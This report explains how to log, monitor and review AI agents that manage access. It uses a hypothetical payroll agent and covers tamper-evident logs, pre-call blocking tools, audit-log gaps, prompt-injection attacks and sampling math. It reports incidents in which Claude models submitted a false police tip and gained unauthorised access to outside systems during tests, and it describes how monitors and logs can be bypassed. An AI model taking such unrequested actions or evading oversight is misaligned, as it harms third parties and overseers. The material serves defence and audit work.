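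Someone with full control of the log can change an entry and rewrite the chain of hashes to match, because anyone can calculate a hash. The company needs to keep a recent hash where that person can't reach it. Suppose an outside auditor receives the latest hash every evening. If tonight's is 0d97, a rewritten chain that ends in b658 will fail the check. Signing the entries with a secret key also helps, as long as the person changing the log can't get the key.

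An intact hash chain doesn't prove that the log is complete. If the harness never recorded an access removal, the chain will still pass verification. Somebody can also cut off the last few entries, and the shorter chain will look valid to anyone who doesn't have a hash from the missing entries.

The chain also does not prove that the entries are true. When a gap in the payroll log made J. Doe look dormant, the harness would have recorded the wrong conclusion, and the chain would have preserved it. An attacker who takes over the computer that writes the log can add false entries, although earlier entries remain protected.

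### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested how much protection each layer of such a system adds. They altered an invented log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two:

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and batches | Batches published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
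| Changing the order | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 90% means nine positions out of ten, and there were no false alarms. In this version of the chain, each entry stores only the previous entry's hash, so no later entry covers the final one. This gap is serious because the most recent action may be the one somebody wants to hide.

After every 100 events, the software builds a Merkle tree from that batch of entries by hashing them in pairs, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. Changing any entry changes this final hash. To prove that an entry belongs to the batch, the company needs to show an auditor only seven other hashes, which don't reveal the contents of the other 99 entries.

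A company could keep two versions of the log and show one to its auditor and the other to a court. This is harder to detect, because each version can be consistent in itself. The Flight Recorder therefore publishes each batch's code, combined with the previous batch's code, on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single organisation can rewrite. A second version of the log would produce codes that differ from the published ones.

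The full system took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Preparing and signing a publication at the end of a batch took around 30 milliseconds. Publishing the codes for 100,000 events would cost an estimated $2.30 on a low-cost network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network.

Most companies wouldn't need a blockchain for a payroll agent. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. Where two organisations already trust the same outside service, using that service may be cheaper. A public ledger is worth considering when the parties to a dispute don't share a service they both trust. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, but it doesn't prescribe any of these techniques.

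The researchers also measured how easily an investigator could search the log. In one test incident, a text search for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search on the named field returned only the correct entry. Because the researchers planted the incident and wrote the searches, the size of the gap means little, but named fields are plausibly easier to search than free text.

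Completeness was not a goal of the design. If a command bypasses the recorder, or someone suppresses an event before it enters a batch, the log contains no sign of it. Special hardware could prove to an outsider that the recorder was running unmodified code, which would make bypassing it harder, but Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this for future work.

### AEGIS

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes software that combines the audit record with a check before each tool call. The software intercepts the call, extracts all the text in its arguments, scans that text for 22 suspicious patterns, and applies the company's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it, or pauses the agent for up to five minutes while a person decides. It signs each decision and adds it to a hash chain.

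An audit record kept by the harness can include attempts that the target system can't log. If the harness blocks an agent's attempt to remove the emergency account, the directory never receives the command, so its log has no entry for it. *Auditable Agents* (2026) notes that AEGIS stores allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls as separate states. With a record of blocked calls, a company could find out that its agent had tried to remove the emergency account four times in a week, even though every attempt failed.

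AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in a set that Yuan and colleagues assembled, and added 8.3 milliseconds to a typical call. It also blocked six of 500 harmless calls, all of them database queries with an "or" condition, which resembles a common attack. The earlier payroll query also uses "or", to include people who have never used their access, so AEGIS might block it too. AEGIS doesn't cover calls that bypass its software, and new kinds of attack may not match its patterns. *Auditable Agents* concludes from the results that such controls are practical to build, but that one layer of them doesn't make an agent safe.

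As Shah and Kathrotia point out, both AEGIS and the Flight Recorder concentrate on tool calls. Neither records what a summary dropped or what remained on the model server after a rollback.

### File access missing from Copilot's log

In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, sometimes summarised a file without the audit log identifying the file. This could happen by accident, but a user could also cause it by wording the request in a certain way. An employee could therefore have read confidential documents through Copilot without leaving the usual record.

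According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Microsoft rated the fault "important" and scheduled a full fix for 17 August. It declined to issue a CVE, the public identifier that security teams use to track a vulnerability, because customers didn't have to install anything and the fault wasn't rated "critical". Microsoft told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers. heise's *AI assistant* adds that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had described the problem at a security conference in August 2024.

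The fix appears to have worked. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a test a few days later in which the log listed the files Copilot had read. But the fix doesn't add the entries missing from before it, and a customer who hasn't heard about the fault may treat a missing entry from that period as proof that nobody opened a file.

A hash chain wouldn't have helped, since nobody had altered any entries. Testing the log can expose such a gap, as it did in a second case involving Microsoft. In August 2025, researchers at Datadog made changes to an agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, then waited a day and searched the log. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that four kinds of change were missing, including removing an agent's sign-in requirement and switching off the logging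 of its conversations.

Microsoft corrected this by October, but in later tests two of the four kinds appeared only occasionally or not at all. In March 2026 Microsoft told Datadog that its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. A company can test its payroll agent the same way by making each type of change on a test account and checking that every expected entry arrives. It can repeat the test after updates.

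### The cost of keeping prompts

An investigator wants the full text of every request, but that text can be sensitive. Rossi might write, "Remove J. Doe's access before the dismissal meeting on Friday." Tickets can contain medical reasons for an absence or a password that someone pasted by mistake. A store of payroll prompts and query results would also give an attacker a list of administrators.

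OpenTelemetry warns that recorded messages are likely to contain personal data. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* describes the omission of prompt text from Microsoft's main audit log as deliberate. Leaving the text out protects employees but makes it harder to tell whether the agent misunderstood a request.

A company can store the text separately, under stricter access rules, and put only a hash of it in the main log. An auditor with permission can later retrieve the text and check it against the hash. Short identifiers need more care because, if employee numbers run from u-0000 to u-9999, anyone can hash all 10,000 and see which one matches an entry. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend keyed hashes, which nobody can calculate without a secret key.

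The Flight Recorder encrypts the contents of each event with a different key. If an auditor is investigating three events out of a thousand, the company can hand over only the keys for those three. But the Flight Recorder derives those keys from a single batch key, so an auditor or court with the batch key could read everything in the batch.

The same structure complicates deletion. Suppose Marino leaves the company and asks it to erase personal data. Altering an old entry would break the hash chain, so the company would instead destroy the decryption key, leaving the contents in place but unreadable. Deleting the event's own key isn't enough, because anyone with the batch key can recalculate it. The company has to destroy or replace the batch key while preserving access to the other events. Since the system derives batch keys from a master secret, the company also has to prevent the old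 batch key from being derived again. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this satisfies the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which depends on the jurisdiction and on whether the remaining data can still be linked to a person.

Detailed records can also create work in a lawsuit. Office 365 for IT Pros relays a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if the log shows Copilot consulted files, the other side may demand them as possible evidence, even if Copilot opened them only briefly during a search. A company needs a retention period that its lawyers and auditors can both accept. Records behind anything in the agent's long-term memory have to be kept as long as the memory itself, so that its source can be traced.

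The basic records take up little space. At 512 bytes each, 1,000 records from one run need about half a megabyte, although a million such runs a day would need half a terabyte. The full text of prompts and query results takes additional space. Agents that work by looking at a screen need far more, because their screenshots must be stored in case the page changes. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that 1,000 screenshots take between hundreds of megabytes and several gigabytes. The payroll agent sends structured commands, so it doesn't need screenshots.

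## Reviewing the agent's actions afterwards

A complete record of D. Marino's removal helps only if someone reads it. A company can use its records to catch a bad action quickly, to find the step that caused it, and to show an auditor that it controlled access properly. Speed matters most for catching bad actions, because J. Doe can't run the payroll until somebody notices the mistake, whereas an auditor may ask about a removal from eleven months ago.

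### Alarms and false alarms

The fastest way to search records is to have code test each new entry against fixed rules. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works on logs that other researchers had published. Some logs came from AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions that Shi and colleagues used to test Progent. Others came from STAC, a collection of 483 attacks in which most steps look harmless on their own.

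Each of the five general rules required the log to show an approval before the agent did something risky, such as deleting things, switching off protection, moving money, sending data out or changing settings. The rules caught 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the AgentDojo attacks that had succeeded against GPT-4o. They also flagged 36 of GPT-4o's 123 harmless runs (29.3%).

That false alarm rate is worse than it sounds, because most requests are harmless. Suppose an access agent handles 10,000 requests a year and ten go badly wrong. At these rates, the rules would catch seven of the ten and flag about 2,930 harmless requests, so a reviewer would check about 420 alarms for each real problem found.

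The main cause was missing information in the logs. None of the AgentDojo logs contained an approval, and neither collection had timestamps. The rules checked for approvals that were almost never there, so in practice they flagged every action of a risky type. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a keyword search would have done the same. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, which often require moving money, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of harmless runs.

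In AgentDojo, the user sends one message and cannot approve anything afterwards. In τ-bench, agents must confirm changes with the user, and 52.5% of the recorded runs contained explicit permission before a change. A company whose harness stores approvals can therefore expect fewer false alarms than this study found, but nobody has measured how many fewer.

More detailed rules helped even with the existing logs. One rule flagged a payment only if the recipient had not appeared in earlier account data. Compared with flagging every payment, this reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless banking runs, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70%. The false alarm rates come from only 25 runs, but the reduction also appeared in 700 runs pooled from many models.

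With approvals and times on record, a rule for the payroll agent can be exact. This query lists every change that lacks a valid approval for that same change:

```sql
SELECT e.*
FROM executed_changes e
LEFT JOIN approvals a
  ON a.approval_id = e.approval_id
 AND a.operation = e.operation
 AND a.identity_id = e.identity_id
 AND a.target_id = e.target_id
 AND e.executed_at BETWEEN a.approved_at AND a.expires_at
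WHERE a.approval_id IS NULL;
```

In a normal week the query returns nothing, so a reviewer can investigate every row it does return. It doesn't detect a second use of the same approval, because that requires counting how many times each approval was used. It also misses any change that is absent from the harness's records. To find those changes, code has to compare the harness's records with the directory's own log and flag the agent's changes that appear only in the directory's log.

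Alarms also have to arrive quickly. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the last harmful call, typically one call earlier. In another 17.7%, a rule fired only at that call. A monitor that checks the log once a night would be too late to stop any of these attacks. But because the general rules raise so many false alarms, Kekatos and colleagues consider them suitable for choosing cases for human review, not for blocking actions.

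#### Actions that look normal

An agent can also do something its user is allowed to do but never asked for. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) describes this problem at supercomputing centres. A researcher who belongs to two projects asks an agent to find out why a job failed in one of them, and hidden text in a log leads the agent to read the other project's data. The centre's records show a valid user reading files that the user is allowed to read. The paper plans a benchmark but has no figures on how often this happens.

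In the payroll case, hidden text in a ticket might lead the agent to add a contractor to Finance Systems while it is working on M. Rossi's request to remove people. The directory's log looks normal because Rossi has permission to add members. A reviewer who sees the addition next to Rossi's sentence will notice that the agent granted access when Rossi had asked to remove it. Code can also check for this particular mismatch.

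What the agent failed to do is harder to notice than what it did. Shah and Kathrotia cite a safety benchmark for coding agents in which neglected duties outnumbered forbidden actions. Off-the-shelf models reviewing coding and terminal work detected at most 49% of the neglected duties. The faulty payroll query caused this kind of omission, and alarms based on the agent's changes would miss it, as the rule check did.

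### A false tip that went unnoticed for ten weeks

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

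The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them through the site, as the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The dates come from CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* and the other reports:

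| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it and stops the testing process | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes a report | 83 |

The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Detection took 72 of the 81 days, so a phone call on the day of discovery would have shortened the delay by only nine days. The testing process also kept running until somebody found the tip.

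Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the tip among several kinds of unintended action, some of them on US government websites. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It notified each agency and briefed the White House. The impact in Philadelphia was small partly because of the spam filter, which Anthropic did not control.

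The tip was probably hard to spot because sending a form is ordinary web activity. The police found no sign of unauthorised access to their systems, so a monitor that checked only for break-ins would have flagged nothing. A payroll agent that removes the wrong person through the proper channel is hard to catch for the same reason.

#### Searching millions of transcripts

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's first search of old transcripts covered about 141,000 of them and found three of the cases. It relied on an AI agent and missed a set of relevant transcripts, which staff came across in August while preparing files for METR, an independent evaluator. These included the fourth case, from January.

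The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million of them (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed more closely. The search found all four known cases again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Anthropic published this result 19 days before it discovered the police tip. The result covers only serious cases, so readers can't tell whether the scan missed the tip or was never meant to find it. Either way, a company should be specific about what a clean result rules out, because finding no break-ins doesn't mean there were no wrong actions.

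Two lessons apply to much smaller systems, such as a company's payroll agent. Reviewers can't find anything in records that are missing from their list, so the company has to confirm that the list is complete before they start reading. It also has to make someone responsible for the review. In a follow-up letter about the security tests, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected network logs and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them.

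Anthropic has since restricted live internet access in its internal evaluations. It also tested new detection and blocking tools on the reported cases, and the tools stopped all of them, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. This is encouraging, but developers can build tools to catch cases they already know about. As with planted errors in database answers, the share they stop could be much lower for unfamiliar cases.

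Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes monitoring both during and after tests. During a test, a classifier checks for attempts to break out of the test environment. If it detects one, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Other monitors read transcripts of finished tests. The same division would suit an access agent, with live blocking for violations that code can recognise and later review for mistakes that look like normal work.

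### Finding the step that went wrong

Once a company knows that a removal was a mistake, it has to find out where the mistake began. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a collection of 184 failures from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. For each failure, three experts identified the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

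The experts spent 84 hours on the task, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own answers. The researchers then had a language model do the job in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. The best score was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step.

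Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, got much better results by tracing how each step depended on earlier ones:

1. A model and ordinary code link related steps, such as a request to a tool and its result, or a retrieved number and the calculation that uses it.
2. The model marks steps that may have violated the task's requirements.
3. It follows the links back to the source of each suspicious step and forward to its effects.
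4. It chooses the step whose correction would most plausibly have saved the task.

In one example, the agents had to count the films that appeared on two top-ten lists. They retrieved the right table at step 12, overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* at step 16, and answered five instead of six at step 19. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

The table compares the exact-step scores on Who&When. The last two rows give the range across three models from 2026.

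| Method | Exact step correct |
|---|---|
| Best method in 2025 | 14.2% |
| Best of the same three methods, newer models | 31.5–37.5% |
| DeFA, newer models | 48.9–52.7% |

The two studies set up their tests somewhat differently, but newer models seem to account for more than half of the improvement. DeFA still missed the exact step about half the time, but it came within three steps in about 70% of cases, which would at least give an investigator a place to start reading.

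On another collection, Who&When Pro, DeFA found the exact step in up to 80.3% of cases. Researchers had deliberately inserted the errors, and the simpler method of reading the whole log scored around 70%. The lower figures are a better guide to failures that arise naturally.

DeFA has to infer the links between steps from the text. A harness that stores those links as it runs leaves much less to infer, which is why Shah and Kathrotia's records did so well on the planted faults in the previous section. All these tests also begin with a known failure, so none of them would help a company that hasn't noticed its mistake.

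#### Tracing J. Doe's removal

Suppose J. Doe reports in January that the payroll role has disappeared. An investigator can work backwards through the records:

| Record | What the investigator finds | Was this step sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | The harness removed the role once, as approved | Yes |
| Approval | L. Bianchi accepted a prompt that gave J. Doe's last use as July | Partly, since Bianchi could have remembered otherwise |
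| Rule check | No rule required a complete usage log | No |
| Access query | The query read the right tables | Yes |
| Data | The payroll database stopped sending logs in August | No |

The earliest fault is the missing log data, which no agent caused. The definition in Who&When doesn't fit this case well because it always assigns the failure to an agent. Repairing the log would restore the data, but the next gap could cause the same mistake unless the company also adds a rule that checks for gaps. It makes sense to fix every step that could have stopped the removal, however early the fault began.

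Identifying the faulty step doesn't settle who is responsible. Shah and Kathrotia distinguish a technical cause from legal or organisational responsibility. Bianchi approved the removal, but an owner has a fair defence if the company's own software confidently gave them a wrong date.

### What standards and laws require

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, usually called SP 800-53, is a catalogue of security requirements. US federal agencies have to apply it, and many companies adopt it by choice or because a contract demands it. Revision 5 dates from 2020, before administrative agents existed, but several of its controls apply to them directly:

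| Control | What it asks for | In the payroll case |
|---|---|---|
| AU-3, content of audit records | What happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome, and who or what was involved | The entry names Rossi as well as the agent |
| AU-6, review of audit records | Review at a set frequency for inappropriate or unusual activity, with findings reported to named roles | Someone reads the agent's records every week |
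| AC-5, separation of duties | Identify duties that different people should hold, and assign access accordingly | Rossi can't review Rossi's own requests |
| AC-6(9), privileged functions | Log each use of a privileged function | Every grant and removal has an entry |

A company could satisfy AU-3 without being able to explain a mistake. The one-line directory entry for Marino's removal would come close to complying if it also named Rossi. AU-6 lets the company decide how often to review, so a yearly review can comply if that is the interval it set. Auditors will usually want to know why it chose that interval.

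The EU's AI Act requires both the providers of systems it classes as high-risk and the organisations using them to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Microsoft's default retention period of 180 days is a few days short of that. The people overseeing such a system must also be able to understand its limits, avoid trusting it too readily, override its output and stop it.

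These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

An administrative agent probably isn't high-risk in its usual form, because the list doesn't include managing access to computer systems. One of the two closest entries covers safety components in critical infrastructure, including digital infrastructure, but the Act's introductory text excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. The other covers employment, including AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour.

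The payroll agent checks whether people have used a permission, not how well they work. If a manager starts using its 90-day lists to identify idle employees, that use comes closer to what the employment entry covers. Products that score people by their behaviour and compare them with their peers are also harder to classify, partly because a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. A company in that position needs legal advice on its particular use.

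Whichever rules apply, an auditor will want evidence that the controls worked throughout the period. A good way to test this is to pick removals at random from the directory's log and ask the company for the request and approval behind each one. A sample drawn from the agent's own records would miss any change that the harness failed to record.

### A review routine

A company could divide the work like this:

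| When | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| After every change | Code looks for a valid approval and compares the result with it | Software, which alerts the security team |
| Every week | Someone reads all grants of privileged access, changes to protected accounts and blocked attempts | A security analyst |
| Every quarter | Someone checks a random sample of requests | An internal auditor |
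| After a trigger | Someone checks every action that could share the same fault | The auditor, with help from the agent's developer |

The reviewer shouldn't be the requester. Rossi knows what the request was supposed to mean and may read that meaning into the agent's answer. Rossi might also have misused the agent, for example to give a friend access. Bianchi shouldn't be the reviewer either, because Bianchi approved some of the actions, and neither should the developer, who has a stake in the agent looking reliable. A small company without an internal auditor could ask a manager from another department or an outside accountant to do the review.

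Several events should trigger a full review:

- a change without a matching approval, or one that appears only in the directory's log
- an attempt to alter the emergency account
- a gap in the usage log or the audit records
- someone getting their access back within a month of losing it
- any serious error in the random sample

The cause of an error determines how far the review extends. If a query left out nested groups, the reviewer has to find every answer that relied on that query. If the usage log had a gap, the reviewer has to check every removal that depended on it. When the model version changes, the reviewer has to take a fresh sample, even if nothing has gone wrong.

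#### Drawing and checking the sample

The auditor should sample requests instead of changes. A list of changes leaves out the people the agent failed to remove, but with a request such as Rossi's, the auditor can check for omissions too. Changes from one request are also not independent. If the agent removes five people because of one bad query, checking all five reveals only one mistake.

After the quarter ends, software can draw the sample at random from the complete list of requests. Nobody then knows in advance which requests the auditor will see, and neither the agent nor the administrators can influence the choice.

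For each request, the auditor works out the right answer by hand from the data as it stood at the time, and only then reads the agent's answer. A fluent explanation could sway an auditor who read it first, as one may have swayed participants in the phone study.

#### How many requests to check

Suppose the agent handles 1% of requests wrongly. The chance that one randomly chosen request is right is 0.99, and the chance that n of them are all right is 0.99ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the auditor needs the chance of finding none to be 5% or less:

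**0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05**

**n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1**

The auditor therefore has to check 299 requests. Lower error rates require much larger samples:

| Error rate to detect | Requests to check |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If all 299 are right, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, but it can't conclude that the rate is zero. If three are wrong, the best estimate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.9%.

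At ten minutes each, 299 checks take about 50 hours. Spreading them over a year means about 75 per quarter, but 75 checks can reliably detect only error rates of about 4% or more. Combining the four quarters works only if the agent stays much the same. If the company changes the model in June, the year's checks are split about evenly between two different agents.

A company with few requests can check fewer. If the agent handled 400 in a year and four were wrong, a sample of 211 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the four. The formula above overstates the sample size needed in this case because it assumes a very large number of requests.

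The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every error. An auditor who notices only half of them would need 598 checks to detect a 1% error rate, because only 0.5% of requests would contain an error they notice. The company can estimate the auditor's miss rate by slipping a few requests with known mistakes into the sample, although real mistakes may be harder to spot.

Random sampling is a poor way to find a single disastrous action. If one request in 10,000 gave an outsider control of the payroll, a sample of 299 requests would have only a 3% chance of including it. The weekly review therefore covers every grant of privileged access, however many routine requests the auditor samples.
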